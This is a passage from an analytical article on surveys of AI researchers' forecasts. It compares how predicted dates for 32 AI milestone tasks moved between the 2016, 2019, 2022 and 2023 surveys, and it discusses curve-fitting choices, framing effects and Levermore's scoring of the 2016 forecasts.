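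Some people may have made the same mistake without being caught. Suppose someone answers 20%, 30% and 50%. If these are cumulative probabilities, as intended, the 50% point is 50 years ahead. If the person was dividing up 100%, they meant 20%, 50% and 100%, and the 50% point is 20 years ahead. Anyone who made this mistake but never gave falling probabilities stayed in the data. Their answers made the fixed-years dates later, so the mistake could account for some of the framing effect.

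### One year or a range?

In a report for AI Impacts, Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much each choice in the analysis matters. He notes that the earlier papers never justified using gamma curves, and he found that least squares produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. The curve often matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Least squares counts this as a small error because the probabilities differ by only ten percentage points, but the chance of the event not happening in that time falls from one in ten to one in several thousand.

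He suggests choosing the curve that minimises the log loss instead. For each point this is −(p ln F + (1 − p) ln(1 − F)), where p is the respondent's probability, F is the curve's probability at the same time and ln is the natural logarithm. It becomes very large when F is almost 0 or 1 and p is far from F. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Neither change made much difference to the pooled forecasts. That is reassuring for HLMI and the occupations, which are the focus of his published comparisons, but less so for tasks expected within ten years, because even a curve that passes exactly through a person's answers for 10, 20 and 50 years depends on an assumption about what happens before year 10.

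How the analysts combine the curves matters more. Adamczewski prefers to take the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the worked example, this reproduces the second respondent's curve, which has a median of 4 years and a 97% chance within 20 years. The average gives a 74% chance within 20 years. Taking the middle value gives a narrower forecast because the result doesn't depend on how far away the outlying views are. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and calls the average a reasonable option. The average seems better for showing the full range of opinion among researchers, and the middle value for describing a typical researcher.

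Adamczewski is much more confident in his advice to report two points on the forecast. His summary gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines can do all human work. These years come from merging the answers about HLMI and the full automation of labour, which is a more debatable step. He also wants charts to show how far respondents differ. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread comes from the framing rather than real disagreement. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable.

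He expects people to remember and repeat a single headline figure, whatever else a paper contains. He checked 20 works that cited the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. An eighth gave dates only for the payment website and fine-tuning tasks.

One year for each of the 39 tasks is easier to take in and to compare across surveys than two. But it can badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a forecast has failed. If the three invented respondents had answered in 2023, their median date would be 2028, but their pooled forecast would still leave a 33% chance that the task wasn't feasible by 2035.

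## How did the dates of the 32 repeated tasks move from 2016 to 2023?

Respondents in 2023 placed at least 26 of the 32 tasks fewer years away than respondents in 2016 had. But the predicted dates of at least 18 tasks moved later, because the expected wait shrank by less than the seven years between the surveys. The dates of a few tasks that had seemed very remote in 2016, such as writing a best-selling novel, moved more than a decade earlier.

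### Why both measures are needed

A median date is the survey year plus the years ahead, so between two surveys:

change in date = change in survey year + change in years ahead

If the median forecast for a task were five years ahead in all three surveys, its date would be 2021 in the 2016 survey, 2027 in the 2022 survey and 2028 in the 2023 survey, a shift of seven years. For the date to stay the same, the forecast would have to shorten by one year for each year that passed between surveys.

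The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, with the task of working out the physical laws of a virtual world. In the 2016 survey it was expected in 14.8 years, or around 2031, and in the 2023 survey it was expected in 12 years, or 2035. The expected wait shortened by almost three years, but the expected date moved about four years later.

The number of years ahead is the better guide to how much work respondents thought was left, but only the calendar date can turn out right or wrong. The two are easy to confuse. In its post announcing the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that best-selling fiction had "dropped by more than half to ~2030", where "more than half" refers to years ahead and 2030 is a calendar date.

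The calendar dates also don't account for the months in which people answered. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were about 15 months apart, but the analysts add the forecast number of years to 2022 or 2023, which treats the surveys as 12 months apart. Any move to an earlier date between those two surveys therefore looks about three months larger than it was.

### The dates, task by task

Grace and colleagues published how many years away each task was forecast to be in the 2016 survey. They published the 2022 and 2023 task dates mostly as points on charts, and the preprint on the 2023 survey gives an exact figure for only two of the repeated tasks.

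Most of the 2023 entries below are therefore limits. They combine the order of the tasks on the chart, which appears to run from earliest to latest, with three published statements:

- The fine-tuning task had a median date of 2028 or earlier, so every task listed before it did too.
- The best-selling novel had a date of about 2030, so tasks listed between fine-tuning and the novel can't be later than that.
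- All but six of the 39 tasks were within ten years, so the other repeated tasks listed after the novel, apart from the two with exact figures, fall between about 2030 and 2033.

The fourth column compares the 2023 date with the 2022 date, using another chart on which Grace and colleagues ranked the tasks by how far their dates fell between the two surveys. They report that 11 tasks moved later, which should be the 11 ranked lowest. That settles the direction for all but two tasks, because one task is on a separate panel with a different scale.

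The last column gives the only task-by-task figures the survey team published for the change between 2022 and 2023. A positive number means the task's predicted date came nearer. The figures cover only respondents who were given the fixed-probabilities framing and use trimmed means, so they won't match the change in the pooled forecast.

| Task | 2016: years ahead (date) | 2023: years ahead (date) | 2023 date against 2022 date | Years nearer, 2022 to 2023 (fixed probabilities only) |
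| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Language and questions* | | | | |
| Translate text like an untrained bilingual | 8.0 (2024) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.7 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 16.6 (2033) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Earlier | 2.5 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitles | 10.0 (2026) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.7 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 (2024) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.7 |
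| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 9.0 (2025) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 1.9 |
| Telephone banking | 8.2 (2024) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 1.2 |
| Easily googled facts | 7.2 (2023) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 1.6 |
| Easily googled open-ended questions | 9.8 (2026) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.3 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 10.0 (2026) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 5.0 |
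| *Images and video* | | | | |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 10 or less (by 2026) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | 0.2 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 9.4 (2025) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Earlier | 1.2 |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 11.6 (2028) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Unclear | 1.9 |
| *Code, mathematics and science* | | | | |
| Python code for a simple algorithm | 8.2 (2024) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.5 |
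| Learn to sort very long lists | 6.2 (2022) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Later | 0.9 |
| Putnam competition | 33.8 (2050) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Earlier | 2.9 |
| Publishable theorems | 43.4 (2059) | 22 (2045) | Unclear | −0.1 |
| Physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 (2031) | 12 (2035) | Earlier | −3.5 |
| *Games* | | | | |
| Angry Birds | 3.0 (2019) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | 0.2 |
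| World Series of Poker | 3.6 (2020) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | 1.0 |
| StarCraft II | 6.0 (2022) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | −0.5 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 6.6 (2023) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | 1.6 |
| All Atari games | 8.8 (2025) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Later | −0.4 |
| Explain a machine's moves | 10.2 (2026) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Earlier | 1.8 |
| Any new game after 10 minutes | 12.4 (2028) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Earlier | 2.4 |
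| Go with human amounts of practice | 17.6 (2034) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Earlier | 1.6 |
| *Robotics* | | | | |
| Fold laundry | 5.6 (2022) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Later | 0.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 (2024) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Later | −0.4 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 (2028) | 7 to 10 (about 2030 to 2033) | Earlier | 3.5 |
| *Writing and music* | | | | |
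| High-school history essay | 9.6 (2026) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Later | 1.2 |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 10.8 (2027) | 5 or less (by 2028) | Earlier | 2.4 |
| US Top 40 song | 11.4 (2027) | 7 or less (by about 2030) | Earlier | 2.6 |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 33.0 (2049) | About 7 (about 2030) | Earlier | 6.1 |

(The 2016 figure for grouping pictures is also a limit. It follows from the published total of 20 tasks within ten years, since only 19 of the others qualify.)

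Other works sometimes summarise the same answers differently. Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 task forecasts in an article for AI Impacts, gives the 2016 survey's median forecast for human-level AI as 2056, whereas the pooled forecast for HLMI is 2061. Comparing figures from his article with those in this table would be risky without checking how he calculated them.

### From 2022 to 2023

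Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the dates of 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. Judging by the chart order, ten of the 11 are StarCraft, LEGO, laundry, both Atari tasks, sorting lists, Angry Birds, poker, the history essay and grouping pictures. The eleventh is either the video from a new angle or the publishable theorems task, which is on the other panel.

The split between tasks that moved earlier and tasks that moved later follows subject matter fairly closely. All nine tasks about language and questions moved earlier, while five of the eight games and two of the three robotics tasks moved later. The essay moved later even though the novel and both songs moved earlier.

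The journal version doesn't directly state which measure these counts use, but they are almost certainly counts of calendar dates. In the fixed-probabilities figures, 27 of the 32 tasks came nearer, but only 23 came nearer by more than the one year needed to move a calendar date earlier. The published count of 21 is much closer to 23 than to 27.

Elsewhere, Grace and colleagues seem to measure in years from the survey rather than by calendar date. They write that all four occupations in the survey, including truck driver, were predicted earlier in 2023 than in 2022. On the chart, though, truck driver fell less than laundry, which is one of the tasks whose dates moved later. The claim and the chart can both be right if the predicted wait for truck driving got slightly shorter while its calendar date moved later.

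On average, the date for a repeated task moved 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Since the calendar year had also advanced by one, the average task was about two years closer. The surveys were actually 15 months apart. Adjusting for that, the average date moved about three quarters of a year earlier, and a few of the 21 tasks may not have moved earlier at all.

One task, writing a novel, accounts for a fair share of the average change. The 2022 survey put it more than twice as many years away as the 2023 survey did, so its date must have moved earlier by at least about six years. The average change for the other 31 tasks would be about 0.8 years.

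The published standard error of this average, 0.18, looks wrong. The usual formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks:

2.0 / √32 ≈ 0.35

Grace and colleagues may have calculated the standard error some other way, but they don't describe one. Dividing the average shift of 1.0 by √32 gives 0.18, so the average may have been used in the formula in place of the standard deviation. The usual margin of two standard errors runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier with a standard error of 0.35, compared with about 0.6 to 1.4 with 0.18. The average shift is still toward earlier dates, but its size is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

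For one task, the physical laws of a virtual world, the pooled date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but people in the fixed-probabilities framing put the task 3.5 years further ahead. Answers in the fixed-years framing may have moved sharply earlier, or a few extreme answers that the trimmed mean leaves out may have shifted the pooled date. Either way, the direction of the change depends on how the analysts summarise the answers.

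### From 2016 to 2023

According to the journal version, 15 tasks moved later than their 2016 dates and three moved earlier, which accounts for only 18 of the 32. These are almost certainly the tasks plotted in the main chart of the 2016 paper, since Grace and colleagues mark exactly 18 tasks in their table as plotted. The count leaves out the other 14, including Python code and the fake song.

The three tasks that moved earlier must be the novel, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, which all moved by more than ten years. Go seems to be a fourth, because its date was 2034 in the 2016 survey (2033.6 before rounding) and within ten years in the 2023 survey, so no later than 2033.

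The count may be correct, because the journal version doesn't specify whether the 15 and the three refer to the 2022 or the 2023 dates. The date for Go moved earlier between those two surveys, so it could have been slightly after 2034 in the 2022 survey and slightly before it in the 2023 survey.

For all 32 tasks, the published figures are enough to settle the direction of 22. At least 18 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016:

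- Angry Birds, poker, laundry, StarCraft, sorting lists and the 20-minute Atari task all had 2016 dates that had passed before 2023 began. Since a median date can't be earlier than the survey, these six had to move later.
- LEGO, the 5 km race, explaining a machine's moves and the laws of a virtual world had 2016 dates between 2024 and 2031. In 2023 each had moved to about 2030 or later, and the virtual world, which had the latest of these 2016 dates, had moved to 2035.
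- The history essay was one of the 15 that moved later, so its 2023 date was after 2025.6. It was also the second earliest of all the tasks in 2023. Seven more tasks had 2016 dates before 2025.6 and came after the essay in 2023, so they must have slipped too. They are ordinary translation, transcription, reading aloud, telephone banking, googled facts, recognising an object seen once, and all Atari games.

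Four tasks moved to earlier dates: the novel, Putnam, theorems and Go. The remaining ten could have moved in either direction. For nine of them, the limits in the table rule out a move of more than about four years. The date for grouping pictures could have moved later by more than that, because its 2016 figure is only an upper limit. The full set of tasks therefore leans towards later dates, as the 18 do, though perhaps less heavily.

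The result is almost the reverse when measured in years from each survey to the predicted date. At least 26 of the 32 tasks were fewer years away in 2023 than in 2016, and none was clearly further away. The six unclear cases are Angry Birds, poker, laundry, sorting lists, LEGO and grouping pictures. At least 13 tasks came nearer but still got a later date. For example, telephone banking went from 8.2 years away to five or less, but it would have had to be just over one year away to keep its 2024 date.

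In the 2016 survey, 12 of the 32 tasks were forecast to be more than ten years away, including three that were more than 30 years away. In the 2023 survey, only two were more than ten years away, and the further of them was 22 years away.

### How the order changed

Comparing the order of the tasks doesn't depend on either measure, because the passing of time affects every task equally. Many neighbouring tasks have dates within a few months of each other, so only large changes in order mean much.

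Several writing and language tasks moved much earlier in the predicted order. The history essay went from about 16th of the 32 tasks in 2016 to second in 2023, and the song that passes for a particular artist's went from 22nd to 11th. Laundry fell from third or fourth to 22nd, LEGO from about 12th to 27th, and sorting long lists from about fifth to 21st. In 2016, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a machine could write a good school essay, but in 2023 they expected the essay first.

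The essay task gained many places in the order even though its date moved later, both between the 2016 and 2023 surveys and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It gained them because the dates of other tasks moved later by more.

### Four tasks through the three surveys

In the 2016 survey, writing simple Python code was dated 2024, 8.2 years ahead, and was roughly the tenth-earliest task. By 2023 it was the earliest of all 39 tasks. Among the tasks on its panel of the chart, only writing a novel, translating a newly discovered language, and the Putnam competition moved earlier by more years between 2022 and 2023.

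The 2023 pooled forecast would match the date forecast in 2016 only if it reached 50% in a little over a year. The limits in the table allow for that, but also for a date as late as 2028. The date moved earlier by a relatively large amount in the 2023 survey, yet still had to fall after that survey. It was therefore probably later than 2024 in the 2022 survey, then moved at least part of the way back in 2023.

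In 2016, the forecast for folding laundry was 5.6 years, or late 2021 before rounding. That date had passed when the 2022 survey opened, so the new date had to be later. The date moved later again in 2023. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing forecast a wait only 0.7 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, which is less than the time between the surveys.

In the 2023 survey, the date for laundry was between 2026 and about 2030. If it was about 2030, laundry was more years away than it had been in the 2016 survey. The dates for Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft also slipped in both later surveys, but in 2023 they were all 2028 or earlier, and laundry's could have been later than that.

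**A best-selling novel.** No other repeated task shows such a large change in both periods. In 2016 the forecast date was 2049, 33 years ahead. AI Impacts reports that the distance fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, to a date of about 2030. That is about seven years ahead of 2023, so the 2022 distance was more than 14 years. The chart's scale also seems to end before 2040, which would put the 2022 date in the second half of the 2030s.

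The predicted date moved at least nine years earlier between 2016 and 2022, and at least another six by 2023. Counted from the year of each survey, the forecast fell from 33 years to roughly 15 and then to about seven. Only 27 people answered this question in 2016, so the starting point is uncertain, but a fall this large is hard to explain by a few unusual answers.

**Publishable theorems** were the most distant repeated task in both 2016 and 2023. The forecast fell from 43.4 years ahead to 22, and the date moved from 2059 to 2045. Most of that change probably came before the 2022 survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the distance grew by only 0.1 years between 2022 and 2023, and on its panel of the chart the date fell less than those for HLMI, surgeons, AI researchers and the full automation of labour.

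HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, almost the same total change as for publishable theorems, and came two years after them in both 2016 and 2023. But nearly all of HLMI's 14-year move happened between 2022 and 2023. If theorems had already reached the mid-2040s by 2022, as the fixed-probabilities answers suggest, respondents to the 2022 survey expected about 15 years between the first machine that could routinely produce publishable mathematics and the first that could do everything else.

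## Why did many dates slip after 2016 although AI advanced?

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, language models became able to hold conversations, answer questions and write working programs. Yet at least 18 of the 32 repeated tasks had later median dates in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Grace and colleagues compare only 18 tasks with 2016 and count 15 later dates and three earlier ones.

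Many dates slipped partly because most had little room to move earlier. In 2016, 20 of the tasks had dates no later than 2026. By October 2023, these dates could move earlier by about three years at most, because a median date can't fall before the survey, but they could move later by any amount. The only four tasks whose dates clearly moved earlier (publishable theorems, the Putnam competition, the best-selling novel and Go) were the four with the most distant dates in 2016.

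This explains why few dates moved much earlier, but not why so many moved later instead of staying the same. Knowing which of the tasks AI could already do helps explain that.

### How accurate were the 2016 forecasts?

Patrick Levermore assessed all 32 tasks in a February 2023 blog post for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. AI Impacts also published the post. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected about nine by then. He called his judgements somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of seven to 15 for the number achieved.

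About six and a half years had passed since the survey. A task counts as feasible when a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so Levermore took the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead and allowed one more year for a public demonstration. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers and took the median answer for each of the three probabilities. For laundry, the medians were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 for 50% and 10 for 90%. His medians can differ noticeably from the pooled forecasts. For the history essay, for example, the chance reaches 50% after 7 years by his figures and after 9.6 years in the pooled forecast.

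He then gave each task the highest of the three probabilities that it had reached within 5.5 years, so laundry got 50%. Tasks that hadn't even reached 10% got 10%.

To compare these probabilities with his verdicts, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of forecasts:

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Here p is the probability given to an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

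| Probability used | Tasks Levermore judged done | Tasks he judged not done | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Poker | None | 0.01 |
| 50% | Grouping pictures; sorting long lists; googled facts | Angry Birds; StarCraft II; half of Atari games after 20 minutes; laundry | 1.75 |
| 10% | Video from a new angle; transcription; Python code; googled open-ended questions; questions with no definite answer; explaining a machine's moves | All three translation tasks; telephone banking; recognising an object seen once; reading aloud; theorems; Putnam; Go; any new game; all Atari games; 5 km race; LEGO; history essay; both songs; best-selling novel; laws of a virtual world | 5.04 |

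The errors add up to 6.80. Dividing by 32 gives 0.21, the score that Levermore reports.

He also scored altered versions of the forecasts. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 gave 0.29. He concludes that the researchers were fairly accurate, and that a general shift in either direction would have made their forecasts less accurate. But applying his rule to his published medians gives about 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones, so the advantage of the real forecasts may be smaller than he found.

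Ten of the 32 tasks succeeded, or 31%, and giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, so the researchers deserve some credit for expecting roughly the right number of successes. They were worse at predicting which tasks would succeed. Levermore tested this by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which gave a much worse score of 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, since the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

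Most of the error comes from the six tasks that had only a 10% chance but that Levermore judged done. All six involve language, speech, video or code. Of the four tasks that had a 50% chance and remained undone, three are games and the fourth is laundry. He thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

### How firm are the verdicts?

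Readers of the post persuaded Levermore to change two verdicts in March 2023. He changed StarCraft to "not done", which had no effect on the overall score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is done. He also changed explaining a machine's moves to "done", which raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Some of the evidence was weak. For ordinary translation, he partly relied on three bilingual friends who thought they were still better than AI. He marked the history essay as not done because he couldn't find a high-scoring essay written entirely by ChatGPT, and one teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot met the standard, but kept his verdict because he considered it too late for his cut-off. Counting the essay as done would raise the score to 0.24.

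In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that two of the tasks they were tracking, poker and all Atari games, had been achieved by 1 January 2022. They calculated that the 2016 respondents would have expected about four, with a 95% range of one to seven. Levermore agrees about poker but not about Atari.

The disagreement over Atari may be about what "all" means. Agent57, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020, but Atari's console had hundreds. If the essay and Atari milestones both counted as met, the score would worsen to 0.26, and the scores for the stretched and shortened forecasts would get worse too. Changes like these affect the exact score more than the claim that the 2016 researchers were about right overall.

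### Tasks that were still undone

Of the 18 tasks known to have later dates in 2023 than in 2016, Levermore judged 13 not done in February 2023, eight months before the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation for these 13 is that they were taking longer than expected. The original forecasts may still have been reasonable, because a median date leaves a 50% chance that the task will take longer.

A forecast date can also slip before it arrives. Suppose that in 2016 the forecast for a task was an exponential curve with a median of eight years, so its date was 2024. In 2023 the task is still undone, and the forecaster has learned nothing else about it. With an exponential curve, the remaining wait doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so the median is eight years again and the new date is 2031. With a narrower curve, the date would slip by less. But on any curve, the news that a task is still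 undone can't make its date earlier without signs of progress.

The 2016 survey gave late 2021 as the date for laundry, but no robot had publicly met the standard by then, so the date had to move. The date for telephone banking was 2024 and slipped before that year arrived, probably because little time was left for a machine to match human operators, including on unusual requests.

The Angry Birds delay is harder to interpret. The 2016 survey's forecast was 2019, but Zhang and colleagues report that AI still hadn't beaten the best human players when they wrote in 2022. Most winners of the annual competition were academic teams with little computing power. The organisers suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to the game, but Levermore thought it more likely that no major lab had seriously tried.

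If the reader is right, the task may have been feasible for years in the survey's sense. Levermore considered four undone tasks: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry and Go. He roughly guessed a 40–50% chance that the top labs would have achieved two of them by February 2023 if they had tried all four a year earlier. But respondents to the later surveys couldn't observe feasibility directly, and many probably took the lack of a demonstration as a sign that the task was hard.

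### Tasks that AI had arguably already done

The remaining five of the 18 tasks are playing poker, sorting long lists, transcribing speech, answering factual questions that can be googled, and explaining a machine's moves. Levermore judged that AI had already done all five, but their predicted dates still moved later.

Poker is the clearest case. The forecast from the 2016 survey was 2020, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top human players in 2019. Zhang's team left poker out of their own survey because AI had already achieved it. The 2022 and 2023 surveys still included it, and their fitted curves could only give dates in the future, so the forecast appeared to slip even though the milestone had been reached early.

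The fitted curves aren't the only cause. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents could enter zero years if they thought a task was already feasible, and at least one person did so in 2016 for all three probabilities on the poker question. Levermore looked briefly at the raw 2022 answers, which don't depend on curve fitting, and found that the median wait was still above zero for many tasks he considered done.

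One reader of his post, who had been working on a similar project, called the 2022 results "total garbage". Respondents had put several tasks about five years away. The reader thought ChatGPT had achieved some of these a few months later and that AI had clearly already achieved at least one before the survey. The reader concluded that the 2016 group had probably done well by luck. Levermore replied that some answers had moved sensibly, such as the median wait for open-ended questions, which had fallen from ten years to about three. But he agreed that, if his verdicts were right, the respondents seemed poorly informed about recent progress.

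That criticism is fair for some tasks, but respondents had other reasons to give a positive number. The question was "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", which suggests the tasks aren't feasible yet. A computer vision researcher may also not know how well the best poker program plays. Others may have applied a stricter standard than Levermore did.

A stricter standard among respondents could explain the largest gap between Levermore's verdicts and the later survey answers. For explaining a machine's moves, the 2023 survey's date was about 2030 to 2033, but Levermore had judged in March 2023 that the task was already done. He had played Scrabble with ChatGPT and liked its explanations. He had also asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play another game and describe what the program was doing and why. The task only requires an explanation that "feels concise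 and complete to a layman", so a convincing explanation might be enough even if it is wrong.

Many respondents may have expected the machine to give its real reasons. In another part of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

### Near misses and strict wording

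Some publicized successes fell just short of the task description. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019, but the survey's task is to beat the *best* human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Zhang et al. and Levermore both concluded that AlphaStar hadn't beaten the best players.

Zhang and colleagues write that AlphaStar used video input, but a reader of Levermore's post says that it did not take the pixels on the screen as input. The reader still thought the task might already be feasible. DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, and the reader saw no reason why an unrestricted version couldn't beat the best players. The reader also saw no reason why a lab couldn't train another program to convert the picture into the input AlphaStar needed. If a leading lab could have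 done both in less than a year, the task was feasible under the survey's definition, even though nobody had done it.

The LEGO milestone leaves similar room for doubt. Assembling one set, or even a hundred, doesn't show that a robot can assemble *any* set. The robot also has to use non-specialised hardware, so a machine designed for handling LEGO bricks wouldn't qualify.

Strict wording helps explain the later dates only in combination with near misses, because respondents in 2016 read nearly the same descriptions. In 2016 a researcher might have assumed that a program able to beat strong StarCraft players would soon beat the champions too. By 2022 it was clear that a program could come very close to a milestone and still not reach it for years.

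### Could the slips be due to chance?

Chance could easily account for some of the individual moves, because respondents differed widely. In the 2016 survey data that Zhang and colleagues published, 14 people answered the laundry question in the fixed-probabilities framing. Their answers for a 50% chance ranged from 1 to 100 years, with a median of 5.5 and a mean of 15.1.

Random error doesn't explain the overall pattern well, however. If each date were equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of the others, at least 15 of 18 would move later only about once in 265 tries. The true probability is higher because the dates of similar tasks tend to move together, but random error should still have moved more than three dates earlier.

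Because the samples were small, the tasks with the earliest dates in 2016 probably included some that happened to get unusually optimistic respondents. A new group would then give later dates for those tasks even if opinion in the field hadn't changed. Some of the most distant tasks would get earlier dates for the opposite reason. This effect could have added to the slips for poker and Angry Birds, and to the large shifts to earlier dates for the novel and the theorems.

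### Simple Python code, from 2016 to 2023

The date for the Python task slipped even though the original forecast was, if anything, too cautious. The system must write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. It is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some worked examples of quicksort.

Grace and colleagues report a pooled 2016 forecast of 8.2 years, or 2024. Levermore's figure is 10 years, the median answer of the 17 people in the fixed-probabilities framing. By either figure, the task had less than a 50% chance of being achieved within 5.5 years, so his rule rounds that chance down to 10%.

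In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a language model trained to write code. It could write quicksort easily, and Levermore counts the task as done. Zach, a colleague who checked his verdicts, disagreed at first because Codex had been given far more than a specification and some examples. It had learned from large amounts of public code, including many versions of quicksort.

Levermore answered that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, not to what it learned from beforehand. Otherwise the description would have said "trained only on". He compared it with the StarCraft task, in which the system is "given a video of the screen" but can surely train on other material first. His reading seems more natural, but the other is possible. The other reading would require the system to work out how to write a sorting program without having seen one, and Codex provides little evidence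 about when that will be feasible.

Levermore judges that AI did the task about three years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. Even so, the forecast date in the 2022 survey was probably later than 2024, and it didn't move earlier again until the 2023 survey.

A split between the two readings could produce this pattern. Suppose that in 2022, 20% of respondents were sure that AI could already do the task, and the other 80% had exponential forecasts with a median of ten years. The pooled forecast would reach 50% after 6.8 years, in about 2029. If the share who were sure rose to 40% in 2023 and the rest kept their ten-year median, it would reach 50% after 2.6 years, in about 2026. Neither date would match the view of either group, since one would think AI could already do the task and the other would expect it to take about ten years.

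### What the 2019 survey adds

Between the first two rounds, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. Their survey included 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and 13 of those had earlier dates in 2019, which at first seems to contradict a steady slip. The date for the novel moved earlier by almost 25 years, and the date for the Putnam competition by 29.

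Fourteen of these tasks are also among the 18 that Grace and colleagues later compared with 2016. Zhang's team also combined the answers differently, by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define the respondents' gamma curves. They recalculated the 2016 dates in the same way, so their comparison is consistent, but their 2016 dates don't match the ones Grace and colleagues published. For all Atari games, for example, the 2016 answers give late 2033 by one method and 2025 by the other.

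The question had also changed, from when a task would be feasible to when it would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check. The new wording should produce later dates, because someone has to do the work and announce it. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that where a date moved earlier, researchers must have become more optimistic.

That would be convincing if nothing else had changed, but the fixed-years framing now used 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. Ten years had been the shortest period on offer, and now it was the longest. The raw answers suggest that this made a large difference:

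| Task | Median chance within 10 years (fixed years), 2016 → 2019 | Median wait for a 50% chance (fixed probabilities), 2016 → 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone banking | 40% → 90% | 6 → 8 years |
| Fold laundry | 55% → 80% | 5.5 → 10 years |
| History essay | 25% → 85% | 7 → 10 years |

For all three tasks, respondents in the fixed-years framing were much more optimistic than before, while those in the fixed-probabilities framing expected a longer wait. The fixed-years answers became more optimistic even for the essay task, which was harder in 2019 because it asked for a ten-page college essay instead of a high-school one. Respondents may have treated the longest period on the list as plenty of time, regardless of its length.

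The fixed-probabilities framing used the same three probabilities in both surveys. In that framing, the median waits imply an earlier calendar date for only seven of the 18 tasks. Each task had just 10 to 26 respondents, and the stricter standard would have pushed dates later. But these answers resemble the later slip much more than the headline figure of 13 does.

Zhang and colleagues also found that most changes in the forecast dates for individual tasks could be due to chance. Only three changes (for grouping pictures, Putnam and Atari) were statistically significant, and only on one of the two tests they used.

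The Atari milestone also shows that researchers may have little warning of a success in their own field. In the 2019 survey, the forecast date for AI to beat professional testers on all the games was 2024. Five to six months after most respondents had answered, DeepMind announced Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues accept as meeting the standard.

The team also asked people who had taken part in 2016 about the same tasks again in 2019. In the fixed-probabilities framing, these people predicted longer waits than they had three years earlier (p = 0.04), although a test on the fitted curves from both framings found no significant difference. Some of the increase may come from the requirement that the result be made public. Still, the increase suggests that the later dates weren't due only to surveying different people each time.

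## Why did dates move earlier between 2022 and 2023?

The most likely reason is that language models improved a great deal between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months after the 2022 survey closed, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The tasks whose predicted dates moved earlier by the most years were mainly about language and writing. But the survey results don't prove that these improvements caused the shift, and for most individual tasks the change is small enough to be due to chance.

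### How firm is the shift?

Grace and colleagues tested the changes using only answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. Those answers are numbers of years, so comparing them doesn't require fitting curves.

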